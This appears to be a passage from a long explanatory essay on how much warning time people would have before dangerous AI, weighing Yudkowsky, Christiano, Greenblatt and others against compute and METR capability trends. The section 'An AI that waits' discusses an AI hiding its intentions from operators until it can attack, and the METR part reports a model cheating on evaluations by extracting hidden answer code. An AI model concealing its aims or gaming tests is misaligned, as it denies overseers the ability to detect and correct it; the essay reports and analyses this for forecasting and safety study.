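In this table, the warning distance affects the available time more than the growth rate does. Growth of fifteenfold instead of fivefold cuts the time by about 40%, while going from the shortest distance to the longest triples it. People also disagree more about the distance. Greenblatt's two methods give estimates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and on Byrnes's view the distance is close to zero.

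The growth rate would matter more if AI took over AI research. Greenblatt's median guess is growth of about six orders of magnitude in the first year after that happens. At that rate, AI progress would cover even the 38,000-fold distance in nine months.

The thresholds in the example are also illustrative. Nobody has shown that the first clear sign of trouble appears at a skilled human level, or that danger starts at strongly superhuman ability. If the first clear sign appeared at the level of the median player, the distance to the danger threshold would grow by 1.7 orders of magnitude at 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, which adds twenty months at tenfold growth per year. But danger could also start sooner, because many fast copies of an AI could be dangerous before any single copy was strongly superhuman. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt assumes that each tenfold increase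 also allows three times as many copies and makes them 25% faster. By the end of the 38,000-fold increase, there would be about 150 times as many copies, each working nearly three times as fast.

Precautions affect the danger level too. Greenblatt thinks people would probably lose control of AIs about six standard deviations beyond the best humans if tens of millions of fast copies were running. If the AIs were only four standard deviations beyond the best humans, and people limited the speed and number of copies, he thinks a large human auditing effort might just barely control them. A developer who prepares well therefore has more time on the same trend.

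Tom Davidson made a separate estimate in calendar time. Astral Codex Ten (2023) reported that he expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Someone who treated the 20% mark as the warning would have three to four years, which falls between the second and third rows of the table at tenfold growth. Davidson used a model of the economy and Greenblatt used exam scores and a board game, so their rough agreement is some evidence that the distance takes years to cross, though neither man was measuring the first sign of a problem.

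The fourth premise can change the answer, because the time available has no limit if developers stop. If they cut the growth rate from tenfold to threefold after a warning, the time roughly doubles. Byrnes thinks slowing down would help very little with the kind of AI he expects. In his view, a deliberate slowdown would need one group that is far ahead of the rest, keeps its methods secret, and is willing to use up its lead on testing. He expects that to add months at best. He also thinks training would need so little hardware that tens of thousands of groups could do it. Yudkowsky expects that if the leading developers back off, somebody else will go ahead. Language models need far more compute, so far fewer developers would have to agree to slow down, and the premise is easier to make false.

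### Precursors with little effect

Besides objecting that the warning distance is short, Yudkowsky doubted in 2021 that the system just before the dangerous one would do anything people would recognise as a warning. His commentary in Yudkowsky and Christiano gives several reasons for rejecting Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI would have nearly the same impact.

Yudkowsky's first reason is that having most of the ideas doesn't mean having most of the ability. A system can contain 19 of the 20 insights behind a later one and still lack 95% of its intelligence. Counting everything it borrowed, AlphaGo added little to existing AI methods, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. Yudkowsky asks where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and carried a tenth of its transactions.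 In a discussion with Christiano and Cotra a few days later, he gives the example of an artificial bacterium. People who have 95% of the technology to make one don't get even 10% of the effect, because an organism that can't quite copy itself never spreads.

Yudkowsky's second reason concerns feedback. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answers that readers take "before" to mean five years when it could mean five days. He again uses the example of a uranium pile, in which each generation of neutrons is some multiple of the last. At a multiple of 0.999, only about one neutron in 22,000 is left after ten thousand generations. At 1.001, the same number of generations multiplies the neutrons about 22,000 times. The multiple has risen by only 0.2%, and someone who watched the output of the first pile would have seen almost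 nothing.

By this formula, if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a system with 95% of a dangerous system's effective compute exists only about eight days before it, and one with half exists less than four months before it. Yudkowsky was talking about ideas, not compute, but the calculation supports his point. A precursor that closely resembles the dangerous system will come shortly before it, so a useful warning has to come from a system that is quite different.

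### Usefulness and the crossover

Christiano mainly replies, as he did about chimpanzees, that developers aim for usefulness, so usefulness should climb steadily. He also argues that if someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could radically transform the world, and collecting six months of profit.

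Yudkowsky objects that this assumes developers already know how to control the most powerful systems they can build, and that investors know which path leads to general intelligence. Transport was a huge industry when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, but hardly any of its research money went into flying machines. A dangerous AI could similarly come from a neglected part of a trillion-dollar field.

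Christiano thinks this gets the history wrong. In the discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said new inventions usually start small and become more like industries as they grow. The Wright brothers' aeroplane needed much improvement before it was important, which is why few people had been working on flight. He asked Yudkowsky to name a technology other than nuclear weapons that had an enormous effect right away. Yudkowsky offered the aeroplane again and said he expected AI to be different from earlier technologies.

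Yudkowsky's examples show that the last version before a breakthrough can be nearly worthless. They are weaker evidence that a breakthrough has its full effect immediately. Amazon and Bitcoin both grew for years after they first worked, and anyone worried about them could have studied them in that time. So even if the last version before a breakthrough gives no warning, a poor early version of the dangerous technology can, provided it isn't already dangerous. That condition is plausible for most abilities but much less so for something that spreads by copying itself.

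But even if Christiano is right, his example leaves little time to correct mistakes. In it, a system that transforms the world comes six months before one that could take it over. That is long enough for investors to make a profit, but people trying to fix a problem would have to notice it, understand it and respond in the same six months.

His argument about the crossover, the point at which AI contributes as much to progress as human researchers do, is stronger. He argues that AI would overtake people well before it could double its own ability in ten seconds, because an earlier version that took a year to double would already have matched them. Similarly, any system that could explode in a day would come years after one that could explode in a month, and the earlier one would have exploded first. So at the crossover AI should improve at about the rate that people had been improving it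 before. He forecast that AI would take around a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as impactful.

This also partly answers the neutron example. A chain reaction that has only just become self-sustaining grows by a tenth of a percent per generation, and it seems explosive because the generations are so short. A generation of AI takes developers months to design, train and test, so a process that barely sustains itself would start slowly and become fast only if that cycle got much shorter.

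Christiano's reply specifies only the initial speed. He said that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three months. If the intervals kept halving, all these further doublings would fit into one year. Progress would be continuous, but the second interval would already be too short for most kinds of correction. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay that criticises Christiano's answer about chimpanzees, describes his continuous takeoff as much faster than any mainstream view.

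He also described a case in which the crossover argument fails. If people refuse to use AI for AI research, or can't, and then one day start, he thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely. AI would have kept improving in the meantime, so it would already be much faster than people when it took over the work. A rule against using AI in AI research could therefore leave less time to correct mistakes if people later dropped it, although it would add time while it held.

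Greenblatt answers Byrnes along similar lines. He expects a weak version of any new kind of AI to come first, and expects developers to combine it with language models, so that it joins the existing trend. More than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, he argues, somebody with a much larger cluster should be able to train a less efficient version that automates much of AI research. Byrnes had already objected that something would have to hold the weak version back for years without stopping it from being impressive, and he can't think what that would be. Greenblatt suggests inefficiency. The first version might need a thousand times more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime, and developers would need time to reduce that. Nobody can settle the question without knowing what the new kind of AI looks like, but most technologies have gone through an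 inefficient early stage, which favours Greenblatt's view.

### An AI that waits

Developers' interest in usefulness helps much less with an ability that nobody sells, such as hiding. Yudkowsky grants that an AI able to hide its actions completely from its operators will come after one able to hide only 95% of their meaning, perhaps two hours after. But he argues that the earlier AI will behave well because it doesn't want its operators to catch it, while the later one will attack, even though it is only slightly better at hiding.

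If people first see the problem when the AI attacks, the warning level equals the danger level, so the ratio between them is 1 and its logarithm is zero. People then have no time to respond at any growth rate, even if every measure of the AI's ability has followed a straight line for ten years.

Yudkowsky applies similar reasoning to the people who run the AI. If their system can almost design revolutionary weapons or factories, showing it off would attract unwelcome attention and still wouldn't let them protect the world, so they keep quiet until it improves. Outsiders then miss the precursor even if the AI itself hides nothing.

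In the conversation that followed, Christiano didn't answer the point about hiding directly, but his general argument suggests a reply. AIs that judge their chances badly should come before AIs that judge them well, so some should act too early and get caught. Suppose that in one of every thousand opportunities, an AI wrongly believes it can escape notice. If developers give it a million opportunities, they should see about a thousand failed attempts. The number could be much lower, because copies of one model tend to make the same judgement, and an AI that acts only when it is nearly certain will rarely be wrong. But for developers to see no attempts at all, the AI would have to go from not thinking about hiding to being very good at it, with hardly any clumsy stage in between.

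Yudkowsky expects AI to go through a clumsy stage and thinks people will misread it. An AI that partly understands its situation will avoid some actions its operators would object to, and the operators will probably be pleased that it knows how to behave. If they do become alarmed and try to fix it, he thinks they will fail, and that they or somebody else will then continue developing AI. He doesn't think a smaller disaster would necessarily help either. If somebody had flown a small plane into a building and killed a hundred people before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the response would not have been a smaller version of the response to those attacks.

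These are two different objections. If an AI avoids trouble while it is weak, the evidence looks like success, and waiting longer doesn't make it clearer. An AI that misbehaves and gets caught gives a real warning, but people may not take it seriously, which is a problem of correction time. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if nearly all the evidence is of the first kind. Even one clear case of an AI that tried to deceive its operators and failed would show that the warning level is below the danger level, though not by how much.

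### The objection that harm waits for adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people on both sides pay too much attention to AI's abilities. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that AI changes the world only as people adopt it, and that organisations, laws and habits change slowly. They also argue that nobody would give an AI consequential decisions until it had worked reliably in less critical settings. On their view, AI that improves tenfold a year in the laboratory doesn't become ten times more dangerous each year.

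Their objection changes the scale for measuring danger. If harm depends on how far people rely on AI, the danger level is a degree of reliance, and the growth rate in the formula is that of reliance. If the use of AI in critical systems doubled every year, closing a hundredfold gap would take more than six and a half years, compared with two years at tenfold annual growth. People could also monitor their reliance on AI and stop increasing it.

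Yudkowsky thinks that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designs one in an hour would change very little. If an AI could build houses cheaply, he expects the rules that already stop people from building houses to stop the AI as well. Christiano expects deployment to speed up gradually, because he thinks AI with an intermediate deployment speed will come between AI that is slow to deploy and AI that is fast to deploy. He also thinks it unlikely that every country would refuse new factories, robots and power lines.

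Yudkowsky argues that AI could be adopted slowly and still bring a sudden end. In his account, the economy barely changes for years, and then "the AI goes off to do its own thing without FDA approval". A company has to wait for the FDA's permission to sell a drug in the US, but a hostile AI can make a poison without it. The AI also doesn't need customers, a sales force or a record of reliable work.

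Slow adoption does delay the harm that comes from hospitals or power companies trusting an AI that then makes terrible mistakes. But the objection is weak if the danger is an AI that takes what it needs, because such an AI doesn't have to wait for people to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's defenders would have to show that an AI can't gain much power that people haven't given it, and that depends more on computer security and human gullibility than on the history of technology.

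Slow adoption could even make a hostile AI more dangerous. Byrnes borrows the term "free energy" for opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet used or closed off, such as computers that nobody has hacked or secured, and people nobody has manipulated or taught to resist manipulation. Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AI could use up these opportunities first. If companies and governments take ten years to adopt defensive AI, most of them will still be there when a hostile system arrives. Byrnes doubts that faster adoption would save anyone, because a much more capable AI would find opportunities that earlier ones couldn't see. His objection holds only if the attacker is far more capable than the defenders. With a smaller gap, the defenders' head start would help them a lot.

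Slow adoption also hides how capable AI has become. Davidson's three to four years start when AI *can* do 20% of jobs. If employers took another two years to use it that widely, people watching the economy would have only one to two years left. People who tested the AI directly would have the full period, but they would have to persuade everyone else with little visible change as evidence.

Byrnes goes furthest and expects no deployment before superintelligence. Training would be so cheap that developers wouldn't need early revenue, and engineers' time would be better spent improving the model than selling it. Developers might also hold the model back because of safety worries or because they were still exploring what it could do. His first two reasons don't apply well to language models, whose developers have to pay for very expensive training runs and so have a strong incentive to sell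 each version while they build the next. Customers then discover many of its faults, and the public sees systems not far behind the best ones in the laboratory. The gap can still be wide enough to matter. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, an internal system six months ahead of the developer's best product has about three times the effective compute of anything outsiders can test.

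## How steep the AI trends are

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. That is about 11.5-fold growth a year, which people who assume that AI's inputs grow tenfold a year can cite as evidence. Under Moore's law, with computing power doubling every two years, the increase over the same period would have been only sevenfold.

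### What happened after 2018

Two months later, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) argued that growth at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. If the price of computing stayed the same, a training run that cost $10 million would cost about $15 billion three years later. The trend did break. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* added newer experiments to OpenAI's graph and found that the largest run had less than doubled in size between 2018 and 2021. The old trend implied about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, so extrapolating it would have overestimated the size of the largest run by a factor of at least five hundred.

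Growth then resumed at a lower rate. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: fourfold to sixfold), or about ten-thousandfold in total. This estimate comes from the November 2026 edition of its *Trends in AI* dashboard. An earlier Epoch AI study, using data up to May 2024, recommended four- to fivefold a year as the baseline for forecasts. These estimates average over many models and years, so they can hide a pause like the one after 2018.

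"Tenfold a year" is out of date as a description of training compute alone. At fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about seventeen months. New models also don't always use more compute than earlier ones. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

### Adding the gains from better algorithms

The figure is easier to defend for effective compute, which also counts the gain from more efficient algorithms. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with a third of the calculations, a developer's existing chips can do the work of three times as many. Estimates of this gain run from about threefold to about sixfold a year and are very uncertain. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, which implies a threefold gain from algorithms when divided by Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold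 growth in training compute. The table combines several possible gains with that fivefold growth.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 2 years 10 months |
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 2 years |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 1 year 8 months |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 1 year 4 months |

So a tenfold rate is on the cautious side for the combined figure and twice the measured rate for training compute.

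The combined figure is also much less certain, because algorithmic gains can't be counted the way chips can. Ege Erdil, who worked on several such estimates at Epoch AI, thinks researchers understand software efficiency poorly. Multiplying compute growth by algorithmic progress assumes that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed for every model by the same factor, whatever the model's size. He thinks most important innovations take large experiments to discover and work only in large models. If he is right, part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from the growth in compute and would fade if that growth stopped.

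### How METR measures time horizons

An AI trained with ten times more compute isn't necessarily ten times more able or dangerous. The best-known attempt to measure ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays skilled people to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. METR has each AI model attempt the same tasks several times, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

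The curve, which METR (2026) sets out in a post on its modelling assumptions, can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^slope)

A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope of 1 should succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.5, it would reach 80% only on tasks of about thirty minutes, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ greatly in reliability. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and an AI usually finishes several times faster.

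| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | about 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | about 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
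| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – |

The first four rows come from METR (2026), which released a larger set of tasks in January. The Opus 4.6 interval comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The last row uses a newer set of tasks. METR published its update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed the figure from the news site The Information.

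### Competing doubling times

How fast the horizon grows depends on which models and tasks are included. The last column shows how long the horizon would take, at each rate, to grow from a 40-hour working week to a 2,000-hour working year.

| Basis | Doubling time | Yearly growth | From a week to a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.0 years |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 2.0 years |
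| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.4 years |
| Press accounts of the old chart | about 4 months | 8-fold | 1.9 years |
| The update of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1.7 years |

The 89-day estimate is the steepest and the least certain, since METR based it on under two years of models and published no uncertainty interval for it. For models since 2023, the interval is 107 to 161 days, or roughly elevenfold to fivefold growth a year. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results, gives 129 days for the same period with data up to April 2026, so several new models had barely changed the estimate.

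The choice of tasks matters about as much as the choice of years. In January, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, even though the models were mostly the same.

The difference between the slow and fast rows is large enough to change plans. Early in 2026, one of the main researchers behind METR's original study still stood by an extrapolation in which AI reached tasks of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. METR (2026) published his remarks on the limits of the method. If the horizon started at one working week in September 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, it would pass 167 hours in the spring of 2027.

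### How far to trust the measurements

METR's measurements were least reliable for the strongest models. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the length of the rest. It believes 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. These errors probably inflate the strongest models' time horizons, because the longest estimates tend to be overestimates.

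In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software, which had penalized steep slopes and so made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task, so the correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. The shape of the curve can also produce odd results. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as succeeding at every task under fifteen minutes, which is better than it really did, the model's horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, because its few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon to about seven hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of them.

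These errors matter less than they seem to. If the true horizon was seven hours instead of twelve, the model was about three-quarters of a doubling behind its score, or less than three months at the November pace. An error in the slope, however, could shift forecasts by years. METR's author similarly says the trend was the important number to estimate, not any single model's horizon. But his colleague Tom Cunningham has noted that people have timed few of the longest tasks, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

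Cheating is harder to correct for. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating.

The tasks are a bigger worry. The critic Nathan Witkin (*Against the METR graph*) objects that they are unrealistic and that METR compared the models with a small, biased sample of people. METR acknowledges that computers can score its tasks automatically, while most jobs involve other people and vague goals. It found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI to look at a computer screen and use it, a gap of five or six doublings, or roughly two years at the recent pace. For the November update, METR also tested work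 that calls for judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Data from AI companies can help show whether the trend holds outside the test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its coding agents completed real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these four success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. At that rate, the horizon doubles every five months, or grows about fivefold a year.

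The same fit gives a much slower trend for reliable work, with the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time rising only from about 13 minutes to about 16. This calculation is crude, since it extends the curve far below the lengths OpenAI reported, but it agrees with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark-based estimates, and finds that it has grown much more slowly than forecasters predicted. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% success a low bar.

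OpenAI's researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress in the company's figures. Reliability also matters more for some dangers than others. Software that fails half the time can't run a company's payroll, but it can still be useful to an attacker who can try a hundred times and needs only one success.

### A steady index and a multiplying horizon

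The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, shows a much gentler trend. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability gained about 6 points a year. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Because the score gains a steady number of points each year, the trend is a straight line on an ordinary, non-logarithmic axis.

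Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon on METR's tasks. By that rule, a gain of 14 points a year implies that the horizon grows about sevenfold a year (2.8 doublings), and 16.4 points implies nearly tenfold growth.

Rapid growth in effective compute can produce steady gains in ability because each gain takes more compute than the last. At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, fifteenfold growth a year adds about 1.4 standard deviations of ability every year. Developers have to repeat that fifteenfold increase each year to keep up the same pace. If effective compute grew only fivefold a year, the yearly gain would fall by about 40%.

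The horizon grows exponentially partly because of how METR spaces the lengths of its tasks. If each task on a test takes a person twice as long as the one before, an AI that masters one more task every four months adds three tasks a year, but its horizon grows eightfold. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this sort of method almost guarantees a straight line on a logarithmic graph. The spacing does turn steady gains into exponential ones, but it doesn't determine how quickly models master the next task, and the horizon would have gone flat if they had stopped improving.

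*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it is as reliable as a person, instead of 50% reliable. Measured this way, the horizon has risen much more steeply than METR's, and may be on a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. So the same few years of AI progress can look like a straight line, an exponential or something steeper. Nobody has a scale for AI on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability* that we can't settle which shape is right without one.

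The choice of scale affects how alarming a graph looks, but not when anything happens. If the warning comes when the best model scores 167 on Epoch's index and the danger comes at 181, then at 14 points a year people have one year between them. Over that same year, the horizon on METR's graph would grow sevenfold.

The trend may also be getting steeper. METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Doubling the rate would halve the time between any two capability levels. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent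 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam adds that part of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

### Two benchmarks that ran out

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that test how efficiently an AI learns something new. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing long sessions, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. The foundation doesn't consider even the higher score proof of AGI, because the puzzles leave out the open-ended complexity of the real world.

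Smooth progress can produce a jump like this because percentage scores change slowly near 0% and 100%. If a test contains only eight-hour tasks, and a model's horizon starts at seven and a half minutes and grows eightfold a year, METR's formula with a slope of 1 gives yearly scores of about 2%, 11%, 50%, 89% and 98%. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from almost zero to most of the way to 100% in six months. Either its puzzles are close together in difficulty or AI improved unusually fast at this kind of puzzle, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

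METR's own tasks became too easy more gradually. When METR introduced them in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. By March 2026, Cotra, who had joined METR, described the set as nearly saturated. In January she had guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours within weeks, and she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the replacement did not arrive until November, so for half a year the most widely watched measure of AI's pace was unreliable for the strongest models.

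### The case for a slowdown

Several of the inputs behind these trends can't keep growing at their present rates. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI's dashboard now puts the increase at 3.5-fold a year. At the newer rate, a cost of $1 billion today would rise to about $150 billion in four years, which very few companies could pay.

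Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute to longer runs and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. Without the longer runs, compute would have grown roughly threefold a year. Chip supply is another constraint. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, its share of the world's supply will double every year, and a run that used 1% of the supply would need all of it in less than seven years. Electricity and construction add delays, since a data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build.

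Part of the recent speed may come from developers' rapid, one-off shift into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Developers could multiply their spending on it quickly while it was a small part of the budget, but once it makes up a large share, that spending can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and compute, expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027.

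In 2025, Erdil estimated that AI would most likely need about twenty years to do all the work that people can do remotely, with about a 30% chance of getting there within ten. He trusted revenue more than benchmarks, because nobody knows how impressive a system must be before it can do a whole job. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, kept growing exponentially at its earlier rate, it would match the world's wages for remote work in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 Nvidia's annualized revenue had been rising by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach the same point. Erdil thought the slower projection was too pessimistic and expected something in between. He noted that the revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly.

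Nvidia's revenue has since grown faster than Erdil's straight line. Fortune reported in August 2026, in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, that sales were 106% higher than a year earlier. That raised annualized revenue by about $200 billion, compared with $80 billion on Erdil's line. His general point that such growth usually slows as the sums get larger could still hold later. But Epoch AI expects the main trends in compute to continue through 2030, so any limits on growth may come too late to help if AI becomes dangerous before then.

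If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, and algorithms kept improving threefold, effective compute, the product of the two, would still grow 7.5-fold a year. A hundredfold increase would then take about two years and three months, compared with one year and eight months at the fifteenfold rate. If Erdil is right that algorithmic progress depends on large experiments, it would slow too. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the hundredfold increase would take nearly three years.

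## Smooth acceleration once AI does AI research

A trend that multiplies effective compute fifteenfold a year is steep, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic graph. The line could also bend upwards, because AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments. Each better model helps them build the next one sooner, so the growth rate rises as the models improve. Progress can still be smooth, with each model only slightly better than the one before it while the wait between models gets shorter.

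### Doublings that come closer together

In Christiano's example of such a curve, AI doubles the speed of AI research, then doubles it again in six months and again in three. In the transcript, Yudkowsky asked whether a doubling would require journal editors to work at double speed too, and Christiano answered that he meant the field's total output, with whatever bottlenecks occur in practice. That standard is demanding, because a company whose engineers write code twice as fast but spend the saved time waiting for experiments to finish hasn't met it.

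The table follows his figures, starting with a doubling that takes a year. Research speed stays constant within each interval and doubles at the end.

| Interval | Research speed | Length in months | Months since the start | Years of progress at the old speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 21 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.75 | 23.25 | 5 |

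The lengths form the series 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + …, which never adds up to more than 24 because each interval takes half the time left before the end of the second year. If the pattern continued indefinitely, research would become infinitely fast after 24 months. That won't happen, if only because a large training run takes months and the fifth interval lasts about three weeks. But the worry doesn't depend on infinite speed, because after 21 months research is already eight times as fast as at the start, and AI has made three years of progress at the original pace.

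When progress accelerates, a later warning also leaves less time to respond. Suppose AI has to improve three-hundredfold between the first clear sign of a problem and the point of danger. At a steady fifteenfold a year, that takes about 25 months. With the acceleration in the table, people get about 18 months if the sign appears at the start, nine if it appears a year later, just as research reaches double speed, and four and a half if it appears six months after that.

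### Where the reactor comparison breaks down

Yudkowsky thought even Christiano's picture was too gentle. He compared AI to a nuclear reaction, which shrinks if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last and grows if it is 1.001 times the size. He thought AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or perhaps an hour, before AI that is great at it.

Comparing AI research to a chain reaction gets the shape of the growth wrong. If each generation of a reaction is 1.001 times the size of the last, the reaction doubles about every 700 generations, and the doublings don't come closer together while that multiple holds. If the multiple falls below 1, the reaction dies out, whereas AI research that gets little help from AI continues at whatever pace people and new chips can sustain. The threshold for AI research instead separates progress that speeds up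 by itself from progress that slows down unless somebody adds more people or chips.

That threshold depends on the returns to research effort. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts the question this way: if the research effort going into AI algorithms doubles while the number of chips stays the same, do the algorithms at least double in quality? Davidson and Houlden call the answer r. It is the number of times that algorithms double in efficiency when the total research effort to date doubles once. Because ideas get harder to find, the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one. But if AIs do the research, better algorithms also supply more researchers, since the same chips can run twice as many AIs. Dividing the extra effort by the extra workforce gives:

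length of each doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

At r = 1 the two effects cancel, so every doubling takes equally long. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. The first doubling in the table takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all further doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 85 years | no limit |
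| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 months | no limit |
| 1 | the same | 10 months | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6 months | 9 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

Ten doublings make the algorithms about a thousand times more efficient. That takes more than six years at the threefold gain a year that some researchers have estimated, but 25 months at r = 0.8, even though progress slows throughout. The threshold determines whether an acceleration can sustain itself, but progress just below it could still be three times faster than today's for two years. The length of the first doubling matters at least as much as the threshold.

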